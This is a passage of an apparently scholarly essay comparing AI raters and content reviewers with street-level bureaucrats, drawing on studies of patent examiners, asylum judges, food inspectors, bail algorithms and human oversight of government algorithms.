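The raters might instead be giving evidence about a fact, such as whether the scene would really help a stalker. People who have supported stalking victims would then be better raters than people who think like the designers, and seven votes for "harmful" would give the designers a reason to change their minds. Coyne points to the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows when a majority is more reliable than its members. If each rater is right 60% of the time and errs independently, a majority of eleven will be right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 25% of the time. Eleven hurried raters who all use the same shortcut provide little more evidence than one. Drift in this role means moving away from the facts, which the designers can do too.

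Raters' answers can also be evidence of what a community thinks. The raters then need no expertise, but they should resemble the community, and the finding is how they split, with 64% considering the scene harmful. Eleven raters are far too few for this, since the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way. The four who disagreed have not made a mistake, so the company would introduce an error if it recorded only the majority's answer or dropped raters who often disagree with the rest.

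In the third role the raters have authority, and the decision of the seven stands even if the designers still think it is wrong. Coyne compares such a panel to a "mini-legislature". Its members must be randomly chosen or representative, and the company has to accept its decisions as binding. The four dissenters have lost a vote, and drift now means the company ignoring the result or filling the panel with people who already agree with it. A freelancer does not have this kind of authority if a labor platform can remove them for giving unexpected answers.

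Coyne would assign raters a role according to the kind of question. Raters can extend a company's judgement on tone, because the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. They would provide evidence about facts when judging whether a medication dose is correct, and evidence about community standards when judging whether a song lyric is offensive. Coyne would give them authority over whether a chatbot should take sides in political controversies. Harmfulness can involve several of these questions at once, so Coyne recommends splitting harmfulness ratings into parts and handling each separately.

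Companies often leave the role unclear. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not say by whose standard. One rater may apply what they take to be company policy while another applies their own view, and Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters so often disagree. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit" and did not select them for agreement. But they ran a chat channel for discussing difficult cases, which reintroduced the researchers' own views.

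Lipsky's theory fits the first role best, because in both cases workers are judged against a policy someone else set. But a company shouldn't claim its raters have one role while using them in another. If it advertises its chatbot as reflecting the public's values but keeps only the raters who agree with its staff, it shifts some of the blame for bad outputs onto the raters without giving up any control.

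### Features of the job that carry over

The most obvious similarity is the heavy workload, although its cause differs. Lipsky thought that demand for free public services would grow to absorb any new staff. Demand for ratings, by contrast, comes from the company. It decides how many conversations to send for rating and how long to allow for each, so it could relieve the pressure by buying fewer ratings or paying for more time. Flagged conversations fall in between, because users produce them but the company sets how sensitive the detection system is.

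The theory's account of vague and conflicting rules fits AI reviewers more fully. A rater told to reward answers that are both helpful and harmless faces much the same problem as a caseworker who must support people while reducing their dependence on support. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl et al., 2025) calls the latitude such rules leave "alignment discretion" and measures how people and models use it. Zhao and Zhang (2025) found a similar "bounded discretion" among moderators at leading Chinese platforms, who balance the conflicting demands of the platforms' stakeholders.

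Like supervisors of street-level bureaucrats, supervisors of AI review find it hard to tell whether a judgement was right. On platforms for small online tasks, software often checks the work by comparing it with other workers' answers or with a known answer. Alkhatib and Bernstein call such programs algorithmic foremen. A human foreman could consider why a piece of work was unusual, whereas the software treats an unusual answer as wrong and may refuse to pay for it. Lipsky expected workers to drift toward whatever their agency measured, and for a rater checked this way, the safest answer is the one most other raters will probably give.

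### Features that do not

Raters never meet the people their ratings affect, so nobody shouts at them, as the man with two children shouted at Zacka, or appeals to their sympathy. This removes much of what Tummers and colleagues classified as moving toward clients or against them, as well as the client's ability to make trouble by arguing. An essay from the Social Science Research Council, an American research organization, describes data workers who upload photographs of their families or homes for training data without even learning what kind of system will use them. Escalation staff are closer to Lipsky's officials, because they read one person's words and decide what happens to that person.

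Raters do have someone to please, the company or contractor paying for the work. According to *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on documenting how datasets are made, workers often assume that the people who wrote the task know best. When an item is ambiguous, they try to judge it as those people would, usually with little idea of what the data is for. This seriously challenges the comparison, because the Boston housing staff resisted a policy they understood, while these workers are trying to follow one they have to guess at. Wrong guesses can still cause drift from the policy, as defiance does. But better information might correct those guesses, and it would not have changed the minds of the Boston staff. Guessing the client's view is also what the first of Coyne's roles requires, but it spoils the data for the other two.

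Weak job security encourages this deference. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) found task instructions that threatened workers with bans and loss of pay for poor answers. In a survey of American data workers by the union CWA, only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and 36% thought they were training AI to replace their own jobs. But such work is not inherently insecure. *The manufacturing of (Un)stability* (2026), based on fieldwork and 21 interviews, reports that content moderation has become a relatively stable occupation for many workers in China.

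Professional identity also varies. Doctors and lawyers who join a public agency bring standards from their professions, which may conflict with the agency's. Most raters have no such training for rating, though a nurse hired to judge medical answers brings nursing standards. *Interpretation Makes All the Difference*, an interview study of TikTok moderators, examines how they construct an organizational identity and use it to handle ambiguity. Workers whose identity comes from their employer probably have less reason to resist the employer's rules than those whose identity comes from a profession.

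Several layers of contractors may separate the rater from whoever wrote the guidelines. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of companies that label images, found that people at different stages of the process decided how to interpret the data. At an outsourcing firm that Miceli and Posada studied, project managers and team leaders passed on the instructions, and workers' concerns hardly ever reached the client. The rule a rater applies may therefore have been reinterpreted by a project manager and then by a team leader. If so, the team leader may have the discretion that matters most, and a study that interviewed only raters would miss it.

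When the employer is a private company, this affects why drift from written rules is wrong more than how it happens. An official who departs from a law overrides an elected legislature, while a rater who departs from a guideline overrides a company that can easily change it. The public has more reason to object to drift when the company has published the rule and bans people for breaking it.

The largest difference is in what happens to a decision afterwards. If seven of eleven police officers are strict and four are lenient, about 64% of speeding drivers meet a strict officer and the rest get off with a warning. Suppose instead that eleven raters compare the two thriller scenes and seven prefer the vaguer one. A reward model that fits this split gives the vaguer scene a lead of 0.56 points, the natural logarithm of 7/4. Fine-tuning then pushes the chatbot toward higher scores, usually with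 a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. In the ideal solution to that problem:

odds of the vaguer scene after training = odds before training × e^(score lead / β)

β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot was equally likely to write either scene before training, a β of 1 makes it write the vaguer one 64% of the time, matching the raters. A β of 0.5 raises this to 75%, and a β of 0.1 raises it to 99.6%. A weak penalty therefore turns a modest majority among the raters into a nearly uniform policy for users, who no longer have a chance of reaching a more lenient officer.

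In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) raises the same worry about AI systems in government, arguing that they often act like Zacka's indifferent bureaucrats and can give a whole agency a single moral disposition. An office of human caseworkers at least contains some people who will notice an unusual case.

Averaging removes some drift. If a hundred raters have unrelated personal leanings, their average varies only a tenth as much as a single rater does, but averaging doesn't reduce a leaning they all share. Opposite dispositions, such as a caregiver's and an enforcer's, will therefore partly cancel out, but a habit that everyone picks up because of the same time limit will not. Lipsky's theory is about these shared habits, so averaging makes it more relevant to raters. Nobody averages the decisions of escalation staff, so their individual dispositions matter as much as they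 do in a welfare office.

### Judges and pieceworkers as alternatives

There are two alternatives to Lipsky's comparison. The first is with judges, which Buyl and colleagues draw on because judges also have to choose when legal principles conflict or don't decide a case. Judges ordinarily explain their decisions and follow earlier ones. Someone who thinks their circumstances are unusual can argue the point, and a higher court can review the decision. If reviewers worked like this, their disagreements should shrink as settled cases accumulated. Facebook's moderators came close to this when they worked through the breastfeeding pictures one by one.

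*Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point* recounts how Meta modeled its Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, on something like the US Supreme Court. The Board published its first decisions in January 2021. But a rater who chooses between two answers often leaves no opinion for the next rater to follow. Judges also have the standing to resist. Pääkkönen and colleagues describe American judges who ignored or openly criticized software that predicted reoffending. The judges could do so because courts treat them as the legitimate decision-makers, a protection that raters lack when they dispute their instructions.

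How much the judicial comparison differs from Lipsky's depends on the kind of judge. Lipsky counted lower-court judges as street-level bureaucrats, and in the court where most cases took a minute or less, careful reasoning from precedent can't have been common. The judicial comparison suits a small team with time to deliberate, such as senior escalation staff, better than it suits a large pool of raters.

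The second comparison is with factory workers on piece rates, who earn a fixed amount for each item they finish. *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework* (Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi, 2017) traces online task work back to the 19th-century astronomer George Airy. Airy divided long calculations into simple steps and posted them to young men who knew basic algebra. Two of them did each calculation and a third person compared the answers. AI companies can use the same check, but agreement on whether a story is harmful is weaker evidence of a right answer than agreement on a sum, because the two reviewers may only share a habit.

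Piece rates worked where an employer could easily measure the product. Between 1938 and 1942 the share of metalworkers on piecework rose from 11% to 60%, but by 1961 it had fallen to 8%. Historians' explanations for the fall include factories moving abroad and the difficulty of evaluating work that had several dimensions of quality. If the second explanation is right, companies should move away from paying per rating as the tasks get harder to check. Some current projects pay by the hour, which fits this prediction but could have other causes. Pieceworkers also organized resistance, as when women who made matches in London went on strike in 1888. Because online workers are scattered, Alkhatib and colleagues expect such action to be limited until the workers have platforms on which to coordinate.

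The three comparisons lead to different expectations about what would happen if a company changed one thing and kept its guidelines the same:

| Change | Reviewers as street-level bureaucrats | Reviewers as judges | Reviewers as pieceworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the time allowed, same pay per case | More careful decisions, perhaps only above some threshold | Little change in how they read the rules | Little change, since finishing early still pays |
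| Hourly pay instead of pay per case, same time limit | Little change | Little change | They use all the time allowed |
| A searchable record of past decisions and reasons | Little change if they have no time to read it | Disagreement falls as they follow precedent | Little change unless it affects their pay |

Piecework explains why a rater would hurry, but not whether a hurried rater will favor helpfulness or harmlessness when the two conflict. Explaining that requires Lipsky's simplifications and stereotypes, or Zacka's dispositions. The piecework comparison is still a useful warning for anyone studying raters paid by the task, because a shortcut that looks like coping with too many cases may be a sensible response to the pay. Researchers can tell the two apart only by varying the time limit and the pay separately.

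## Natural experiments and trials in public agencies

The US Patent and Trademark Office comes close to varying time and pay separately. When it promotes examiners, it raises their pay and cuts the hours allowed for each application. It also gives pay rises for length of service, which don't change the hours. If examiners grant more patents after promotions but not after length-of-service rises, the reduced time is a better explanation than the higher pay.

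In a natural experiment, researchers compare results for similar workers or cases that an organization's ordinary rules happen to put in different conditions. In a randomized trial, the researchers assign the conditions themselves, at random.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A patent examiner spends an average of nineteen hours on an application, which includes reading it, searching earlier patents and publications for anything similar, writing to the applicant and answering the applicant's arguments. American law presumes that the applicant is entitled to a patent, so the examiner has to grant one unless they find and explain a reason to refuse. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, therefore predicted that examiners short of time would err mostly by granting patents they should have refused.

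Frakes and Wasserman tested this on almost 1.2 million patent applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a team, so a newly promoted examiner should not get easier ones. They also compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, in case the office tends to promote lenient people.

The hours below are for artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and compound tools, one of the simplest. The grant rates cover all fields, and the increases are in percentage points.

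| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 | Same rise, adjusted for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 13, with some power to sign off alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
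| 14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The two estimates differ because examiners usually gain experience as they are promoted. On either estimate, examiners whose time fell by about half granted considerably more patents. The office granted 68% of applications overall.

Examiners also seem to have put less effort into each review. Refusing a patent because the invention is obvious takes the most work, since the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Between grades 7 and 14, the share of rejections based on obviousness fell by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 45%. Examiners found a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted, which is a rough sign that they searched less.

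The additional grants could still have been correct. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at American patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by examiners at grade 14 were 7 percentage points less likely to be granted in both places than patents granted by examiners at grade 7.

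The extra patents may have been weak. Suppose, in round numbers, that an examiner grants 60 of every 100 applications before the cuts and 70 afterwards, and that the share of those patents that would also succeed in Europe and Japan falls from 50% to 43%. About 30 patents would then succeed there both before and after the cuts, so almost none of the ten extra patents would. The true figure could be higher, because inventions filed in all three places may differ from the rest.

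The main rival explanation is that examiners became more lenient because supervisors stopped checking their decisions. Examiners gain the power to sign off some decisions alone late in grade 13, and all of them at grade 14. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that brought no new authority. Supervisors could have informally relaxed their checks at those points too, but Frakes and Wasserman found that an examiner's grant rate jumped at promotion and eventually fell again over the years in the same grade. By the ninth year at grade 14, it was more than 5 points below its level at the start of that grade. For supervision to explain this pattern, supervisors would have had to relax their checks suddenly and then slowly tighten them again. Pay is also an unlikely explanation, because examiners kept receiving ordinary pay rises during those years.

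The later fall suggests that examiners learn to do better work within a tighter limit, which is partly good news. It doesn't settle Lipsky's doubt about whether people drop their shortcuts when they get time back, because examiners' hours mostly went down. The estimates for the lower grades also depend on examiners who stayed there unusually long, because the effects of promotion and experience are hard to separate for those promoted quickly.

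Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a grade 7 examiner. Their rough costing suggests that savings on later lawsuits would more than pay for the extra hours. But with a fixed budget, more time per application means a longer queue. An agency's managers can see a queue more easily than a bad patent, so they may allow too little time.

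### When the outcome depends on the official

Officials who do the same job under the same law can also differ widely in their decisions. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag examined decisions at every level of the American asylum system, including 133,000 by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. These officials have to decide whether an applicant has a "well-founded fear" of persecution, a phrase that leaves a lot to judgement.

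JURIST (2007), a legal news service, reported that a Chinese applicant had a 76% chance of winning asylum in the immigration court in Orlando and a 7% chance in Atlanta. However, the two courts may receive different kinds of applicants, even from the same country. Comparing judges within one office is more reliable, because the office assigns cases without regard to their merits. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) cites two New York judges who each heard more than a hundred cases. One granted asylum to 6% of applicants and the other to 91%.

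Chance can't explain a gap that wide. Two judges who each grant half of all cases in the long run would usually both grant between 40% and 60% of a random hundred. The gap also means that, given the same applicants, the two New York judges would reach different results in at least 85% of cases. Similar grant rates don't guarantee agreement, though, since two judges who each grant half their cases might choose opposite halves.

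An applicant's chances also depended strongly on the judge's gender and previous career, and on whether the applicant had a lawyer. The result for having a lawyer is harder to interpret, because people with strong cases may find one more easily.

Ho found similar gaps in other agencies. In 2013, one disability judge in the San Francisco Bay Area granted 15% of claims and another granted more than 90%. In Illinois, 409 child-welfare case managers received cases almost at random but differed in how often children were removed from their parents. These comparisons are evidence that the outcome depends on something other than the case, but they can't identify which official is right.

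Later work suggests that appeals do not even out the differences between judges. Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, review a 2016 study in which David Hausman found that the Board of Immigration Appeals failed to make judges more uniform because the cases it saw were unrepresentative. They also report a 2014 study in which Miller and colleagues found that the Board deferred more to judges when its own workload was higher. This is only an association, but Lipsky's account of scarce time would predict it for the people doing the checking. Miller and colleagues add that a judge can most easily avoid review by granting the applicant some form of relief.

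Ramji-Nogales and colleagues preferred better training and more independent appeals, and did not recommend quotas for judges. A quota could make grant rates equal while judges still chose different people. In a response summarized in Washington University in St. Louis's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky agreed that the disparities were dramatic but cautioned against drastic remedies.

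### Food inspectors who checked each other

Peer review is a gentler remedy, and Ho tested it in a randomized trial at the health department of King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The department had about 11,000 food businesses to inspect, according to Elias and Ho in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*. Inspectors normally worked alone, applying a food code based on a federal model of nearly 800 pages. Two of them had disagreed about whether the raw eggs in one restaurant's Caesar dressing were a violation.

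The researchers randomly assigned half the inspection staff to peer review. For 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week inspecting with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection, and each scored the violations independently. The department used their disagreements to choose topics for weekly meetings, where the group looked at photographs from inspections, clarified the code and discussed how to use their discretion. The other half carried on as before.

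Two inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed nearly 60% of the time. To find out whether peer review changed how inspectors worked alone, Ho compared more than 28,000 solo inspections by members of both groups. Inspectors in the peer review group detected 17% to 19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the group also became more consistent in citing violations.

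Inspectors said they learned from each other, though managers had feared they would quarrel. One inspector, Ray Solis, regularly asked delicatessen managers to take apart their meat slicers, because a slicer that looks clean can hide salmonella. Colleagues learned to do the same by watching him. Another inspector wrote, "I do not feel so alone, which is nice." The county later made peer review standard practice.

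The trial is strong evidence that the program changed behavior, but it can't separate the effect of the joint visits from that of the weekly meetings because the inspectors received both. The main outcome was the number of violations cited, and more citations are an improvement only if the violations were real and worth citing. Becky Elias, who wrote about the trial with Ho, also managed the food safety program. The control group worked in the same department and may have picked up some of the new habits, which would make the measured effect too small.

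### Why quality review failed at the veterans' board

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans and their families about benefits. From 2003 to 2016, full-time attorneys checked a random 5% to 10% of the judges' draft decisions before the Board issued them. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft. The program was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases that a higher court sent back.

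Because the selection was random, *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) could compare the outcomes of checked and unchecked decisions. The researchers had records of nearly 600,000 cases. Even 5% of those is about 30,000 checked drafts, enough to measure an outcome recorded for every case to within about 0.6 percentage points. One of the researchers, David Ames, had previously run the Board's quality review office.

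The review did not appreciably change how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent their cases back. Ho and colleagues concluded that the program's two aims conflicted. The Board reported an accuracy rate, and every error the attorneys recorded lowered it.

For example, suppose 30 of every 100 drafts contain an error that would not survive in court. Attorneys who catch all 30 will improve the decisions but report an accuracy of only 70%. If they write memos about just the six most obvious errors, they will report 94% and leave the other 24 uncorrected. Ho and Marcus's opinion article *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* argued that the program gave the Board "no incentive to improve" and gave Congress no meaningful measure of its performance.

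A companion paper, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, draws on interviews with senior officials at three federal agencies. The officials had struggled for years to balance the number of decisions against their quality, and were often unsure what quality checks were for. The veterans' board still checks a random sample of drafts each month for types of error that it defines itself, and it also tracks what happens in court. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the board had not fully assessed why its common errors occurred.

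That omission points to a difference from King County, where colleagues discussed what a rule meant when two inspectors disagreed, and everyone could apply the answer to the next restaurant. A memo to a judge corrected only one draft. The inspectors also had no accuracy score to protect, so admitting a disagreement did them no harm.

Timing does not explain the difference. The veterans' attorneys checked drafts before the decisions went out, when errors were still easy to correct. Their checks had no measurable effect, even though Ho and Sherman found that ongoing methods, such as peer review, tend to work better than audits and appeals after the event.

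The comparison between the two programs is still imperfect. Reversal in court is a harder test than the number of violations cited, and peer review might have looked less impressive if Ho had been able to count cases of food poisoning. The studies also measured different effects. Ho examined whether inspectors worked differently when alone, while the main analysis at the veterans' board compared checked and unchecked drafts. If judges took more care with every draft because it might be checked, that comparison would not show it.

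### Other trials of supervision

Peer review has produced weaker results elsewhere. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) reports a trial that recruited 336 scientific experts to comment on patent applications over three years. Examiners who received the comments searched more and granted fewer patents in the first round, but the effects were smaller and the process was more expensive than supporters had hoped. The experts were outsiders who sent comments on single applications, so the examiners did not have the regular conversations that the inspectors had.

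Peer review in science offers another comparison. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, finds that evaluations of the same work vary with who reviews it and what they know about the subject. Reviewers also seem better at rejecting weak work than at ranking strong work, which matters for raters, who may have to choose between two good answers. Boudreau adds that few experiments have tested how best to combine several reviewers' opinions into one decision.

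Closer monitoring can also change behavior, though the effects often fade. In a call-center experiment that Ho and Sherman describe, managers called back some of the people whose pledges the workers had recorded. Workers cheated less when they were more likely to be caught, but some responded more than others. In other trials, the benefits shrank when managers lost interest. In India, for example, local administrators let nurses claim more and more "exempt days" from an attendance scheme.

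Performance scores can be poor guides to how well a program works, even when nobody cheats. American job-training centers were judged partly by how many trainees had work thirteen weeks after finishing. Burt Barnow compared measures of this kind with results from a randomized experiment at 16 sites and found only a weak relationship between a site's score and how much its training helped. Staff also manipulated trainees' finish dates.

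Who pays checkers also affects how honestly they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely underreported pollution. In a two-year trial, researchers had some auditors paid from a central fund instead. These auditors reported more honestly, and more factories had to cut their pollution.

Ho and Sherman warn that the evidence overall is thin. In 2017 they knew of only one randomized trial of peer review in a government agency, the one in King County. They also noticed that randomized trials found no effect far more often than less rigorous studies did. One possible reason is that researchers leave disappointing results from small, cheap studies unpublished.

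### When caseworkers depart from the usual rule

Peer review makes officials' decisions more alike, which is an improvement only if the differences were mistakes. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) used the St. Louis homelessness records described earlier to look for cases where departing from the usual choice might have helped people.

They predicted placements with decision trees limited to four questions. Their later work on budgeted exceptions also used short trees. One branch assigned transitional housing to men with a monthly income of $666.50 or less who had called the hotline before or were under 23. When a household that received transitional housing was compared with one that did not, the tree ranked the one that received it higher 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For emergency shelter, the figure was about 76%.

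The short trees correctly predicted 9,481 of 12,546 placements. Pokharel and colleagues treated the other 3,065, about a quarter, as uses of discretion. They focused on 688 households that received transitional housing when the trees predicted shelter, and 749 that received shelter when the trees predicted transitional housing.

To judge these choices, they estimated how much each household would gain from transitional housing:

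benefit = probability of returning to homelessness after shelter − probability of returning after transitional housing

They then drew 1,000 random groups of 688 from all the households predicted to get shelter. The 688 that caseworkers had moved up to transitional housing had a higher average benefit than the random groups. For the 749 moved down to shelter, a similar test found no sign that caseworkers had picked people whose losses would be unusually small or large. Caseworkers therefore seem to have given the better program to people who would gain more from it, though they hadn't seen any of these predictions.

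In both directions, the exceptions went to households that were less vulnerable than average for their group. Under federal guidelines, caseworkers were often supposed to put the most vulnerable first, but their agencies' funding depended on how many people left homelessness for good. The exceptions served the second goal better. They don't look like simple cherry-picking, though, because a household that would have done well anywhere would have had a low benefit score.

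The evidence is weaker than a trial's because nobody assigned the placements at random and the benefits are a model's estimates. Those estimates could be wrong if caseworkers noticed something missing from the records. A more complex model predicted both kinds of placement far better than the short trees, with scores of about 94% and 95%, so a good deal of what the researchers called discretion may have been a consistent but more complicated rule. That would make the decisions less arbitrary, but they could still be unfair.

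### Applying these results to AI review

The patent study is most relevant to content reviewers, whose decisions often have a default. Examiners in a hurry granted patents because refusing took more work. A content reviewer who can approve a post with one click, but has to explain a removal, should likewise miss more violations when given less time. If removal is easier, time pressure should lead to more wrongful removals. For a rater choosing between two answers, the study suggests less checking, but it doesn't show which answer the rater will favor. All this assumes the time limit is tight enough to matter. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over from professionals with nineteen hours to reviewers with a few minutes.

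The asylum findings apply where one reviewer's decision stands, as it may when escalation staff ban a user. A company can test for differences between reviewers more easily than an immigration court can, because the company decides who reviews each case. Suppose it gives two reviewers 200 random cases each from the same queue, and one finds violations in 20% of them and the other in 40%. Chance would very rarely produce such a gap, and at least a fifth of users would have gotten a different result from the other reviewer.

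Peer review should transfer best to stable teams whose members can talk to each other during paid hours. Many AI companies already have two people judge the same item, but King County also had its staff discuss why they disagreed. Raters who never learn why they disagreed can't clarify the guideline for next time. Freelancers who join a project for a few weeks may also leave before the discussions help much. Peer review also makes sense only if the company wants one interpretation. If it wants to know what different communities find offensive, discussion could remove the differences it is trying to measure.

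When a company outsources review, the contractor may check its own reviewers and report an accuracy score to the company. If its contract depends on that score, the contractor has the same reason to overlook errors as the veterans' board had. The Gujarat trial suggests that the company should choose and pay the checkers itself. Pollution audits are very different work, but the auditors faced the same conflict of interest.

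Useful exceptions depend on the worker knowing something that the rule leaves out. Escalation staff who read a whole conversation may know such things, while a rater who sees one request and two answers usually knows much less. To test its reviewers' exceptions as Pokharel and colleagues did, a company would also need to know how the cases turned out. The St. Louis records showed who became homeless again. For a banned user, the company would have to find out whether the person had been planning to hurt anyone.

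## Officials who check the output of algorithms

Many judges, police officers and child-welfare workers now receive a risk score or recommendation from an algorithm before they decide a case. They usually still make the decision, and their agencies count on them to notice when the algorithm is wrong. These officials are street-level bureaucrats in Lipsky's original sense, and they also oversee AI, much like a content reviewer who confirms or dismisses an automated flag or a rater who checks an AI grader's scores.

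### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many laws let governments use algorithms as long as a person oversees them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful," but the person is generally supposed to be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information.

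Green mainly objects that people have rarely shown these abilities. Freedom to disagree with an algorithm doesn't help if people disagree in the wrong cases, as they did in most of the research Green reviews. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system despite evidence against it, has persisted in studies even after training and explicit instructions to check. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were.

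It is also strange for agencies to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 2016, when it let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a decision. If the score does change decisions, the court needed a better safeguard than the judge's discretion.

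Human oversight can also put the blame on the wrong people. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief noted that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. The officers had investigated badly, but the department's leaders had chosen the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96% of the time.

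Green would replace this approach with "institutional oversight", which starts before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to explain in writing why using the algorithm is acceptable, how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in tests. If the plan relied on human oversight, the agency would also need evidence that people could provide it. Green suggests experiments with ordinary people, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the algorithm is in use. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can use only with the City Council's approval.

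This would reverse the burden of proof, since agencies could no longer assume that oversight works. Green accepts that better methods may emerge, such as asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But even perfect oversight would only correct an algorithm's errors, and some uses would still be unjust if the algorithm made no errors.

### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

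Bail is a good test of Green's main objection because the law can give judges a single goal that researchers can measure. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. When deciding whether to release defendants before trial, the judges could by law consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scored this risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

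A strict judge's defendants may commit little misconduct simply because few of them are released. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved.

Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, where they could not miss a court date. To estimate what they would have done if released, the economists relied on judges on the same shift receiving cases almost at random. When a judge released nearly everyone below a certain score, the economists could see how that whole group behaved. They fitted a line through the results for all the judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

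In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the journal version of the paper gives the same figure. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

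The averages help explain how a judge could do worse than chance. Of the defendants who were released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The economists estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the other 17% would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%:

0.83 × 15.9% + 0.17 × 9% ≈ 14.7%

This suggests that the judges detained people who were, on average, safer than those they released. But the 14.7% could be off by about two points, which makes the 9% very rough and could even reverse the comparison.

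The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify exactly which judges these were, so the economists compared a somewhat larger group of likely high performers with the rest. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information in its score in nearly the same way. The only characteristic that distinguished the groups was a background in law enforcement, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and having a law degree made no difference.

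The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they also detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. When the economists surveyed the judges about setting money bail, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

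Judges might also override the algorithm because they care about something other than total misconduct. The economists checked this by measuring missed court dates alone, new arrests alone, and all misconduct weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar, and 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm on the weighted measure. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so a concern for fairness doesn't explain the poor results of the others. A new arrest is still an imperfect measure of a new crime, because arrests depend partly on whom the police watch.

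### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

Workers at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handled a faulty algorithm better. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that combines hundreds of administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool also flags families whose children have the highest predicted risk of being removed from home. A worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged case.

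The county later discovered that some database searches had returned zeros instead of a family's real history, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) works out what the scores should have been and compares them with the workers' decisions.

The workers did take the tool into account. After it arrived, they sent 71% of the highest-risk cases for investigation, up from 58%. But they often overrode scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they sent on were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had good reasons to override the scores.

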